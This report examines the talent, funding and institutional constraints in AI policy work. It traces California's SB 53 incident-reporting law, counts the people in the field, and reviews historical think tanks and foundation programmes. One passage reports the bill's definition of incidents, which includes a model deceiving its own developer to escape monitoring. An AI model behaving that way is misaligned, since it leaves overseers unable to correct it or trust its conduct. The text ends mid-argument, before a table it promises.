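# Talent and Institution-Building Constraints in AI Policy Work

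## What is AI policy work, and who does it?

AI policy work is research, advocacy, advice and public service concerned with what governments and AI companies should do about artificial intelligence. The people who do it include researchers who write papers on how a regulator might test a model, people who draft bills, lobbyists who oppose them, and officials at the agencies that have to apply them. The field is small, and most of its specialist organisations are less than ten years old. People in the field disagree about whether it is held back by too few people with the right judgement, too little money to employ them, or too few organisations able to turn both into usable policy.

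### From a report to a reporting portal

A rule now in force in California shows who does what in AI policy. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Newsom said he wanted a law based on firmer evidence, and he convened a working group to provide it. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's proposals, in a final report published on 17 June 2025, included a reporting system for AI incidents, modeled on those that governments use to track medical complications and equipment failures. Reporting would be mandatory for developers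 and voluntary for users.

Wiener had the idea in draft law three weeks later. He announced the new text of his next bill, SB 53, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), and credited the working group, which had itself endorsed no bill. The draft gave developers 15 days to tell the state's Attorney General about a "critical safety incident". That term covered four things:

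- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model);
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control that injures people or damages property;
- a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this.

Wiener had help from outside groups. In California, such a group can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means that it helps draft the text and then defends it. The California Legislature's floor analysis names three groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality; Encode, which began as a youth movement; and Secure AI Project, which works on severe risks from advanced AI. Outside groups had done much the same for the vetoed bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* credits that bill's three co-sponsors, including Encode,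 with much of its detail.

Opponents of SB 53 made their case mostly in meetings at Wiener's office rather than in newspaper columns, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. They complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about when California should treat developers as compliant. Supporters spoke at public hearings, where Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action explained to legislators why the state needed its own computing cluster, another part of the bill, according to a CalMatters transcript.

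Legislative staff, who are little known outside Sacramento, did some of the most consequential work. Before a hearing on 16 July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared the bill's 15-day reporting deadline with the 72 hours in a similar New York bill. They also doubted that the Attorney General was the right official to notify of an imminent threat. Wiener agreed to amendments that would require developers to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if a threat was imminent, and the state to publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year.

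By September, amendments had scaled back the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Theft of model weights now counted as an incident only if it resulted in death or injury. The amendments also removed the independent audits due from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the fullest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Incident reports would go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Anthropic supported the bill by then, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still opposed it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised another late change, which narrowed which employees the law protects when they report a danger.

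Newsom signed SB 53 that month. In the part of the original idea that survived, developers have 15 days to file an ordinary report and 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent, and only the Attorney General can seek fines (McGuireWoods, 2025). Developers and members of the public file their reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Civil servants handle the last step. They must review all the developers' reports and may review those from the public. Their first annual summary is due in 2027, but as Johnson (2025) pointed out, the public will not learn from it which models caused the incidents.

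In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare further safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described this as a revival of parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November, his office published next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The same people turn up at several points along this route. In November, Carnegie published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to applying the law. Scott Singer of Carnegie was the lead writer, and the guide credits eighteen writers and advisers in all. Six of them had taken new posts by the time it appeared. Michael Chen had gone from Oxford to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that applies the rule. Cuéllar had gone to Anthropic, one of the companies that must obey it. Two others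 had joined Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and Dean Ball had left a think tank for OpenAI. These eighteen people are not a representative sample, but in a field this small, an organization that hires someone often leaves another with a vacancy.

### The employers

Carnegie is a **think tank**, an organisation outside government that produces research and advice meant to influence policy. Other think tanks start from different premises. The American Enterprise Institute, on the free-market right, published *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws on advanced AI that California, New York and Illinois have passed. The Foundation for American Innovation, also on the right, wants the United States to build technology faster. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute starts from the rights of people affected by AI systems.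 GovAI studies how to manage the risks of the most advanced models, and took on 11 new research scholars in its last reporting year.

University centres do similar work and can draw on their university's name and students. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University writes mainly for national-security officials. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence has a broader academic remit. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University is sceptical of regulation in general, including AI regulation.

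An **advocacy organisation** mainly tries to persuade officials or the public to adopt particular policies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund does this out of concern that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is more concerned with algorithms that discriminate in hiring, housing or policing. The Chamber of Progress argues for lighter rules so that companies can develop and sell AI more quickly.

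The people who write and apply AI rules work in government, including legislative offices, state agencies and technical bodies. Among the technical bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, and the European AI Office oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. AI companies have policy teams that represent them to government, and these teams sometimes disagree with each other, as they did over SB 53. Investors have policy teams too, such as the one at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that fought SB 1047 on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech".

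### Why research and lobbying live apart

In the US, an organisation's tax status affects how much it can lobby. A **501(c)(3)** organisation is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not campaign for candidates. Many charities opt for a formula that lets them spend up to 20% of their first $500,000 on lobbying and a falling share of anything beyond that, with total lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A **501(c)(4)** organisation may lobby without limit for its cause, but its donors get no deduction.

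Lobbying has a narrow meaning here. It includes asking a legislator to vote for a particular bill, but generally not a fair-minded analysis of that bill, even one that reaches a conclusion, or comments to an agency on a draft regulation. Groups that want to do both lobbying and other policy work therefore often set up two legal entities, and the word "Action" in a name is a common sign of the one that lobbies.

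The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, illustrates the division. It would require exporters to fit advanced AI chips with a way to verify their location, so that officials could detect smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses whether location checks would work, what they would need and whether they are worth the cost. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish foreign-policy think tank, issued an alert in March supporting the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also urges Congress to pass it. FDD Action's camp is worried about China and the Action Fund's about catastrophe, but the two groups make nearly the same argument for the bill.

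The deduction also favors donations for research over donations for lobbying. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar, giving $100 for research costs the donor $65, while giving $100 for unlimited lobbying costs the full $100. Private foundations also pay a penalty tax on grants they earmark for lobbying. Under these rules, research would attract more money than lobbying even if every donor thought the two equally useful.

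### How many people

Nobody keeps an official count of the people who work on AI policy. The best-known figure for the United States comes from Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. In 2025 he went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people by job title. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, about 3.6 to one. Researchers also brief officials, so Green-Lowe assumed that they spend a tenth of their time doing so and are half as effective as professional advocates. The ratio was still nearly three to one.

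His count of "fewer than 60 advocates" excludes government employees, technical researchers, his own ten colleagues and anyone who thinks AI companies should be left to decide for themselves. That last exclusion removes much of the industry lobby, so the count covers one side of the argument, not everyone paid to talk to Congress about AI. He also kept the list of names private, and he was arguing at the time for moving people and money into advocacy. The ratio is probably right in direction, but I would not rely on the exact figure.

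A second count, from 2025, found 489 full-time equivalents doing non-technical AI safety work at 45 organisations worldwide, compared with a rough estimate of 100 people in 2022. Its compiler found organisations with an AI search tool, visited their websites and guessed what share of each staff worked on the subject. The total includes government bodies, with 50 people at the European AI Office, and ten people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but nobody at Anthropic. It also omits Carnegie and two of the three groups that sponsored SB 53. Other errors inflate the total. A researcher at a Cambridge centre with 25 people on the list thought that perhaps a quarter of them belonged there. The list has five people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group, while Green-Lowe's count has twelve.

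The figures from 2026 cover different groups of people. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Center for AI and Digital Policy have?* (2026) puts the Washington organisation's staff at about 115 in June, up from 77 in 2023. This is twice Green-Lowe's total for all US advocates, which suggests that Revelio counts staff much more loosely. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) reports a Stanford finding that "AI governance roles" grew by 17% in 2025, but in business that phrase usually means jobs managing a company's own use of AI. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) estimates that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, and most of those people are engineers and scientists, not policy staff.

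A reasonable guess is that several hundred people worldwide work on AI policy at organisations that specialise in the risks of advanced AI. The total would be much larger if it included civil-rights groups, trade associations and corporate lobbyists, which neither count from 2025 covers properly.

### Three terms for what is scarce

A headcount cannot show why a field is small. For that, people in AI policy borrow three terms from economics and philanthropy.

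A **talent constraint** exists when employing one more suitable person would add more to the work than spending the same money elsewhere. For example, a think tank might budget $150,000 a year for someone to run its work on state laws, interview forty people and hire none, even though the right person would achieve more than $150,000 spent anywhere else in the field.

A **funding constraint** exists when suitable people and projects lack money. For example, two experienced lobbyists may have a plan and good contacts in a legislature but no one to pay their salaries.

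**Absorptive capacity** is the amount of new money a field can spend well in a given period with the people and organisations it has. If ten organisations can each train and supervise five new employees this year, the field can make good use of about fifty new salaries. A donor who offers to pay for two hundred will have to delay most of that spending.

Both constraints can hold at once in different parts of the field. The lobbyists can't use the think tank's money if its donors gave it for research, and if the think tank needs an expert on chips, the lobbyists may not be qualified.

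## How were earlier policy research organisations built?

Americans have been founding policy research organisations for more than a century. Most founders lacked something they needed at the start, as some had experts but nowhere to employ them, while others had a donor and an argument but hardly anyone trained to make it. More recently, two large foundations funded a whole policy field for years and then left it, and both paid outside evaluators to study the results.

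### Brookings and RAND

In 1916 a group of educators, lawyers, businessmen and financiers set up the Institute for Government Research in Washington. One of them was Robert S. Brookings, who had made his fortune in St. Louis. The Brookings Institution's *Our History* calls the institute the first private organisation devoted to the factual study of national policy. Its director, the economist William F. Willoughby, began with a project for the Bureau of Internal Revenue, but his real interest was the federal budget. At the time, nobody in the executive branch drew up a single annual budget for the government. Willoughby told a House committee this, then drafted the legislation that became the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, five years after the institute was founded.

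Brookings himself bought military supplies for the government during the First World War and became convinced that it needed better economic research and better-trained civil servants. He created an Institute of Economics in 1922, with money from the Carnegie Corporation, and a graduate school soon after. All three bodies merged in 1927 to form the Brookings Institution. It soon stopped granting degrees, so the first function it dropped was the one meant to produce new experts. Brookings died in 1932. Harold Moulton, a critic of the New Deal, led the institution for the next two decades. Rebuilding the staff took a new president and large foundation grants in the 1950s.

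As the Second World War ended, General "Hap" Arnold of the Army Air Forces wanted to keep the civilian scientists who had helped to win it, and RAND grew out of that effort. The Air Forces gave the Douglas Aircraft Company a contract for "Project RAND", short for research and development. Its first assignment was to design a satellite within three weeks, according to RAND's *Our History*. The project grew to employ 200 researchers in fields from aerodynamics to psychology.

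RAND advised the Air Force on what to buy, which was awkward while it was part of Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer, and in 1948 it became an independent nonprofit. An interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation and a bank loan that Ford guaranteed gave RAND $1 million in working capital, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. Ford enlarged its loan in 1952 so that RAND could take on other subjects. By then RAND had also begun to study the Soviet leadership, a field it helped to create. Franklin Collbohm, an engineer from Douglas, ran the organisation until 1967. Air Force contracts paid for most of the work throughout, so RAND needed a donor only for the move to independence.

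Both organisations had a customer in government from the start, because officials already wanted a budget system or a satellite study. Their first experts were already trained, but the organisations had to offer them a kind of job that universities and the civil service did not.

### The Heritage Foundation

Edwin Feulner and Paul Weyrich, two congressional aides who thought that conservative research reached Capitol Hill too late, opened the Heritage Foundation in 1973. Feulner liked to tell how the American Enterprise Institute had delivered a study of supersonic airliners just after the Senate voted on them in 1971, because its president did not want to influence the outcome. Joseph Coors, the brewer, gave Heritage its first $250,000, and Richard Mellon Scaife, an heir to the Mellon banking fortune, became an even larger donor.

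Heritage hired young analysts, many of them from congressional offices, and asked them for papers short enough for a legislator to read on the way in from the airport. Its best-known product, *Mandate for Leadership*, was a plan of more than a thousand pages for running each federal department. It reached Ronald Reagan's advisers just after he won the 1980 election. By Heritage's own count, the administration adopted or attempted about 60% of the plan's roughly 2,000 recommendations in its first year, but Reagan's appointees already wanted to do many of them.

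Feulner led Heritage from 1977 to 2013. He built a mailing list of small donors, which made the foundation less dependent on Coors and Scaife, and in 2010 Heritage added a lobbying arm, Heritage Action. Replacing Feulner was harder than replacing the first donors. The board dismissed his successor, former senator Jim DeMint, after four years and brought Feulner back, in his mid-seventies, to lead Heritage while it looked for someone else. Although Heritage had money, staff and a famous name by then, it still behaved in this respect like a **founder-led organisation**, one whose direction depends mainly on the people who started it.

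### Law and economics, and the Federalist Society

Law and economics studies legal rules through the incentives they create, such as whether a rule on accidents makes drivers take enough care. Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) is the standard history of the field's rise, and Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) summarises it for Open Philanthropy. The field took shape at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. The economist Friedrich Hayek arranged for Aaron Director, one of its founders, to come to Chicago with money from the Volker Fund.

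For a long time the field had plenty of ideas but few people. Henry Manne, a law professor who was good at raising money, set out to train more. He ran seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and a similar programme for federal judges. He also set up fellowships that put economists through law school, and a research centre that began in Miami and eventually moved to George Mason University. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of Manne's seminars, including future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas.

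The John M. Olin Foundation learned of law and economics from Manne and became the field's largest funder. In the early 1980s it began paying for programmes at elite law schools, expecting others to copy them. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, eight more universities took Olin money between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989, or a little over $9 million in 2017 dollars, which is a small sum for changing how American law schools teach. It helped that the subject was largely unexplored. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that "doing great work was easy" because economists had never looked at whole areas of law. The Olin Foundation spent the last of its money and closed in 2005, as its founder had wished, and by then the universities employed the field's professors.

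The same circle of donors did much worse with lawsuits. In the 1970s they funded regional conservative law firms that worked closely with local businessmen. Despite their free-market principles, the businessmen tended to support state favours that helped their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that condemned nearly the whole effort. He told donors to organise by issue rather than region, move to Washington, rely less on business, compete for students at the universities and stop counting easy outputs such as briefs filed in other people's cases. Several foundations took the advice and had moved their money by the 1990s. Two newer firms, the Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991), later won important Supreme Court cases.

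The Federalist Society was another beneficiary. Conservative students at Yale and Chicago who felt out of place in their law schools started it in 1982. It takes no positions and brings no cases, and it mostly holds debates. In Teles's account, the debates had useful by-products: they drew in recruits, gave them confidence, made their ideas respectable and introduced them to one another. Administrations that wanted conservative judges could find candidates through these networks. In his first term, which began 35 years after the first student conference, Donald Trump chose his Supreme Court nominees from lists that Leonard Leo, a senior figure at the Society, had helped draw up. By then the student founders had long since moved on to other careers, and Eugene Meyer, an early hire, had run the office for most of those 35 years.

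### Ten years of money for cyber policy

In 2014 the Hewlett Foundation set out to build the field of cybersecurity policy. Governments and companies were spending heavily on cybersecurity with little policy to guide them. Few people understood both the technology and the policy, and some technologists and policy experts didn't trust each other. Hewlett planned the programme for five years and later extended it to ten years. It cost $163.6 million, including $157 million in 344 grants, according to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which the foundation commissioned.

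The Hewlett Foundation funded universities first. MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley received $15 million each, and for the first few years those three grants made up about 70% of the money Hewlett had approved, according to the foundation's *Evaluation of network building* (2018). In 2017 the staff replaced small grants to many think tanks with larger, longer and more flexible grants to a few. They chose the Carnegie Endowment, the free-market R Street Institute, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the CyberPeace Institute. Carnegie and the Georgetown centre now also work on AI policy, so part of that field was built with money Hewlett gave for a neighbouring one.

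Enrolment in cyber policy courses rose at the universities Hewlett funded, and other universities started courses too. The evaluators also found that demand for the graduates was still low, and one expert they interviewed wanted more effort to go into helping people get jobs. Training may therefore not fix a **talent constraint** if there are too few jobs for the people trained. If a master's programme produces forty graduates a year who know both encryption and administrative law, but agencies and think tanks have only ten openings, most of the forty will do something else.

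Hewlett always meant to leave, and it paid for fundraising help to prepare its grantees. The evaluators expected the university programmes to last, but were much less sure that the think tanks and other non-academic groups had the money to survive. A university can keep paying a professor out of tuition and endowment, whereas a think tank that loses a grant usually has to find another one or let someone go.

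Some of the people interviewed thought Hewlett had made this problem worse by giving so generously at the start. Other foundations saw a rich funder already there and may have concluded that they weren't needed. The opposite view is that one funder had to start alone, because few foundations will take the first risk in a field whose results are this hard to measure. Both views could be right, and inviting partners earlier would have been an easy precaution.

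The evaluation's praise is not fully reliable. Informing Change relied largely on interviews with Hewlett's grantees, staff, consultants and fellow funders, many of whom got part of their budget from the programme. It did not compare cyber policy with a similar field that Hewlett did not fund, and cyber policy would surely have grown after 2014 anyway, as attacks multiplied. The doubts about the think tanks' finances are more believable, since neither the foundation nor its grantees had any reason to exaggerate them to outsiders.

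### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on reducing nuclear danger since the 1980s. In the mid-2010s a new president, Julia Stasch, concentrated its money on a few time-limited "Big Bets", and the nuclear one distributed $130.2 million to 94 organisations, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. Outside evaluators reported in 2020 that grantees had helped keep talks between governments going and had produced credible proposals, but they found no "line of sight" from this work to MacArthur's large goal. Stasch and Emma Belcher, who ran the nuclear programme, had left by then. In February 2021 the foundation emailed its grantees that it was pulling out. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said he knew of nobody in the field who had expected it.

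MacArthur had been giving about $15 million a year, about a third of all private funding for nuclear issues, which Alexandra Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) put at roughly $47 million annually. Several organisations had few other large donors. Toma, who had worked at an association of peace and security funders, predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

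The foundation tried to soften its exit by spending about $30 million more over three years, and its evaluators followed the grantees until 2024. Ten established organisations received a total of $12.8 million to spend as they liked. By the end, nearly half of them had found some replacement money, though most still doubted that they could carry on as before, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Thirteen grantees received $5.5 million to bring new kinds of people into the field. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had joined recently were the first to leave, because money was short and working conditions were poor. The leaders, many of whom had been there for decades, mostly stayed.

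This pattern is weaker than the exodus Toma predicted and rests on a few interviews, but it is still worrying. When a big funder leaves, an organisation protects its senior staff and core programme and cuts fellowships and junior posts first. The damage shows up ten or fifteen years later, when there is nobody to promote.

New money arrived slowly. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks, expected to give about $10 million a year. In April 2025 it joined the Carnegie Corporation of New York and two other funders in a consortium with an initial $10.2 million to spend over two years, as Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported. The consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications. The funders awarded $5.4 million, out of more than $68 million in proposals they thought promising, according to Longview Philanthropy's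 *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

That page is partly meant to attract donors, and "promising" is the funders' own word. But even if only a quarter of those proposals deserved the money, the consortium would still have funded less than a third of the good ones. Nuclear policy after MacArthur looks like a clear case of a funding constraint, and the field still relies heavily on one donor. The Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026).

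MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, defended the exit by arguing that a foundation that never ends a programme can never start one. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association objected that nobody should have expected a breakthrough within five or ten years, because governments have been trying to stop producing material for nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Palfrey's point is fair, but it doesn't explain why the foundation dropped the field instead of setting it a more realistic goal. Some organisations were safe, including Tierney's, which he described as "very stable" because MacArthur paid for only a modest part of its budget.

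### What scholars have concluded

Andrew Rich, a political scientist, counted fewer than 70 think tanks in the United States in 1970 and more than 300 by the end of the century. He wrote in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004) that many of the newcomers were openly ideological, with conservative ones outnumbering liberal ones by about two to one, and that they put much more effort into marketing than Brookings or RAND had. Rich thought this did harm, because once legislators expect a think tank to reach the conclusion its donors like, they use its research only to argue their side, stop learning from it, and become suspicious of more careful researchers too. He also found that experts had most influence early, before politicians had taken sides, although think tanks were most visible in the final debate over a bill.

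The writer Michael Lind has gone further, arguing that conservative foundations ended up silencing dissent among the people they paid and that progressive foundations later did the same. Benjamin Soskis, in *Progressive Philanthropy and “The Groups” Critique*, contrasts this with the more familiar story that progressives envy the right's patient donors. Lind's argument is a polemic without measurements, but he and Rich describe the same tradeoff, in which a clear ideology makes it easier for a think tank to raise money and harder to convince anyone who doesn't already agree.

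The sociologist Thomas Medvetz doubts that think tanks were ever a separate kind of institution with fixed standards. *Think Tanks in America* (2012) treats them as hybrids that borrow from universities, political offices, businesses and the media. In his account, a successful policy expert has to be something of a scholar, a political aide, a salesman and a broadcaster, and doing too much of any one of these damages the others. An expert loses the attention of Congress by writing only for journals, or the respect of economists by appearing on television every night. His argument helps explain why these jobs are hard to fill, since universities train people for one of the four roles and often punish them for practising the rest.

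Teles credits the conservative donors with facing their failures honestly, as they did with the Horowitz report. They funded many projects, watched what happened and moved their money accordingly. They trusted their own knowledge of the people they funded more than numerical targets, because the most valuable results, such as a change in what law professors think worth discussing, took decades and were hard to count. New organisations usually did better than reformed old ones. Teles also warns against building copies of the Federalist Society, which worked because it supplied what conservative lawyers in the 1980s happened to lack.

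The two recent foundation programmes departed from this advice in different ways. MacArthur held its grantees to an outcome that depended on the Russian and US governments, and gave up when that outcome looked out of reach. Hewlett shifted from funding many organisations to concentrating on a few, which gave those few the freedom to hire but left them with more funding to replace once its grants ended. Hewlett's choice finds some support in another history by Soskis, published by Open Philanthropy, of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank that grew out of one donor's long commitment. Think tanks in the same area without such money came to rely on short-term contracts for the United Nations and other agencies, and had little time left to develop their own ideas.

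Muehlhauser studied a wider set of fields, mainly to see what a funder interested in the risks of advanced AI could learn from them. He mainly concluded that most of the obvious ways to build a young field (workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres, student groups) have been tried and often work. In bioethics, between $10 million and $20 million in funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s helped philosophers and theologians take over a subject that American doctors had neglected. The Hartford Foundation spent $451 million on geriatrics through 560 grants, with some disappointments and considerable success. Open Philanthropy reached a similar view in an older piece, *Philanthropy's Success Stories*. In the casebook of foundations' achievements it reviewed, choosing an important and neglected problem seemed to matter more than any clever strategy for solving it.

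### Survivors, luck and time

Case studies of successes are poor evidence of what causes success. If a hundred donors fund fellowships and ten of their fields flourish, those ten will get histories, and every history will mention fellowships. Brookings and RAND have archivists and anniversary pages, while hardly anyone writes up a policy institute that closed after six years. Organisations that do respected work can close too, as the Office of Technology Assessment did when Congress shut it in 1995. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because good sources existed, which biases the sample further, and he warns that he spent less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement.

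The few failures on record are therefore especially informative, and they count against the simplest lesson, that patient funding works. Philanthropists have sustained cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology for decades, and both fields remain tiny. The science may be wrong, but Muehlhauser tentatively suggests that advocates also hurt themselves by courting the public before they had done much research and by insulting scientists in neighbouring fields whose help they needed. MacArthur funded nuclear policy work for forty years, but the field never acquired a broad base of donors. The first conservative law firms had the same sort of backers as law and economics, but achieved little before those backers moved their money elsewhere. Successful donors were patient with people but dropped projects that were making no progress, which is harder to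 copy than patience alone.

Credit is also difficult to assign. *Agenda Setting*, a guide for donors by John J. Miller and Karl Zinsmeister, calls welfare reform perhaps the Bradley Foundation's greatest achievement. The claim is plausible. Other conservative foundations had paid Charles Murray to expand an article into *Losing Ground*, his 1984 attack on the welfare system. In 1986 Bradley spent $300,000 on a year of meetings at which conservative and liberal scholars agreed that able adults should contribute something in return for benefits. It also funded Marvin Olasky, a Heritage fellow who wrote a history of private charity, and a Wisconsin institute whose polls showed legislators that reform was popular. Between 1989 and 1999 the share of Wisconsin families on welfare fell from over 7% to under 2%.

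Yet the turning point in Wisconsin was a failed bluff. In 1993 Democratic legislators voted to abolish the state's welfare system, expecting the Republican governor, Tommy Thompson, to veto the bill and take the blame for blocking change, but he signed it. Bradley's scholars deserve some credit for having a replacement ready, but no grant created the opening for it. Even under the old rules, the boom of the 1990s would have moved many people into work.

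Environmental law is an even better warning, because public alarm did much of what a larger staff might otherwise have had to do. In 1969 the American environmental movement had two full-time lobbyists. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act that year with almost no involvement from the main environmental groups. The clause that requires agencies to study the effects of their projects was nearly left out of the final text. Environmentalists noticed only later that they could sue under it, and friendly courts then read it broadly. The share of Americans who named pollution among the problems most in need of government attention had risen from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. By 1975 the twelve leading groups employed 40 lobbyists in total, still fewer than the number of AI policy advocates in Green-Lowe's count.

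Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason free-market economics succeeded may be that its policies favoured large companies and wealthy people, who could afford to promote them. The same methods would probably achieve less for a cause without rich beneficiaries.

Law and economics took about forty years to go from a few scholars in Chicago to the mainstream of American law schools, and the Federalist Society took almost as long to shape the Supreme Court. Many people in AI policy believe that the most important decisions will come within a few years, and the AI policy organisations founded since 2015 are too new to have shown whether they can last for decades. Other organisations succeeded much faster. RAND delivered its first report within months, Brookings had the budget law it sought in five years, and Heritage got its plan to a president-elect in under eight. All three could hire people who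 already knew the work, and officials wanted what they produced. In the two slower cases, the founders first had to train a new profession and then wait for its members to rise. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that how quickly funding produces influence depends heavily on whether the experts already exist.

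## What judgement does AI policy work need, and why is it scarce?

Employers in AI policy often say they can't find **policy judgement**, the ability to tell which policies would help, which are feasible and what to do next when evidence is thin. The term covers at least four abilities, which people usually learn in different places. California's rule on reporting AI incidents needed all four.

Drafting an incident-reporting law requires understanding the technology well enough to know what an incident is. A thief who copies a model's weights can keep the copy indefinitely, remove its safety training and use it months later. A drafter who knows this will want developers to report a theft immediately. The legislature ended up counting a theft only if it leads to death or injury, when a warning is much less useful.

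Knowing how an institution makes decisions in practice is a separate skill. Committee staff doubted that the Attorney General's office, which is staffed by litigators, was the right place to send an urgent warning, even though the Attorney General enforces the law and so seemed the obvious person to receive the reports. People mostly learn this skill by working in or near a government, and it transfers poorly from one government to another. Someone who knows how a British ministry clears a decision may not know how Sacramento does it.

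Judging whether a policy does more good than harm is even harder, because a sensible rule can backfire. A company that must report every incident it finds has a reason to look less hard for them, and a government file describing unfixed weaknesses is a target for theft. An analyst has to weigh these risks against the value of early warning, with hardly any data on either.

Finally, somebody must turn the conclusion into instructions. "Report promptly" is too vague to obey. Companies' lawyers will settle whatever the drafter leaves open, so the drafter has to decide whether a 15-day deadline runs from when the incident happens or from when the company discovers it, and who files the report if the developer has licensed the model to another firm.

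### What employers said they wanted

The most detailed account of hiring needs in the field is now more than three years old. It draws on semi-structured interviews that Sam Clarke held in 2023 with a small number of people who were hiring for AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. He also talked to two people about technical work that would be useful for governance.

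Every organisation wanted people for what Clarke called policy development, which means working out concrete proposals for what governments or AI companies should do. Demand had risen because chances to get a policy adopted had become more frequent. These people were scarce partly because the work combines the last two of the four abilities. The same person has to judge whether, say, an agreement to limit the spread of advanced AI would be good for the world, and then work out what a particular official would have to do to carry it out. People who enjoy one of these tasks often find the other boring.

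Otherwise, the employers wanted different things. GovAI wanted researchers who could run their own research programme with little supervision. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was hiring for work on computing power, the conduct of AI companies, China, and US regulation. It had only recently found a research manager, and the lack of one had held back its growth. Think tanks close to government needed people who could write a decision memo quickly when an opportunity arose and change plans when the politics changed. AI companies also wanted staff who could build agreement among their colleagues.

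Clarke's two technical contacts described a different gap. An organisation can hire an outside engineer to answer a well-defined question, such as how fast a certain chip runs a certain program. It is much harder to outsource a question like how well developers will be able to train AI across many separate sites, because the researcher first has to work out what the question means and which version matters for policy. Clarke found that researchers who could do this were especially scarce.

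His interviewees also complained that many junior researchers were comfortable with abstractions but knew too few facts, such as what powers an agency has, how the United States regulated cybersecurity, or what competition law allows. Some put a lot of effort into learning which organisation was working on what, which counts for little in hiring because it is easy to pick up on the job. Others wrote badly or couldn't break a large question into useful parts. Most of these faults look fixable in a year or two.

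Clarke presented the findings on junior staff as anecdotal, and his other findings also warrant some caution. He didn't say how many people he interviewed, and the organisations he named belong to the part of the field that worries most about severe risks. A civil-rights group or a trade association might have given him a different list. Employers asked what they need also tend to describe the ideal candidate, though they may do well with someone less impressive.

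There is less evidence from 2025 and 2026, but it supports the same conclusion. According to one account of hiring across AI safety, there are plenty of bright young applicants but too few people with perhaps six or more years of work experience who can manage others, set a strategy and build a team. This shortage is reportedly worst in grantmaking. The account covers technical work as well as policy.

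### One in ten thousand

A simple calculation shows why a combination of ordinary talents can be so rare. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that one candidate in ten is good enough at each of the four abilities, and that being good at one says nothing about being good at another. The share of candidates with all four is then

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

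An organisation that attracted a thousand applicants would have about a 10% chance of finding even one such person among them.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the abilities are independent. Clever, hard-working people tend to be better than average at several things, so the abilities are probably correlated to some extent. The table shows how the result changes with the correlation between abilities, if each ability follows a bell curve and one candidate in ten still passes on it.

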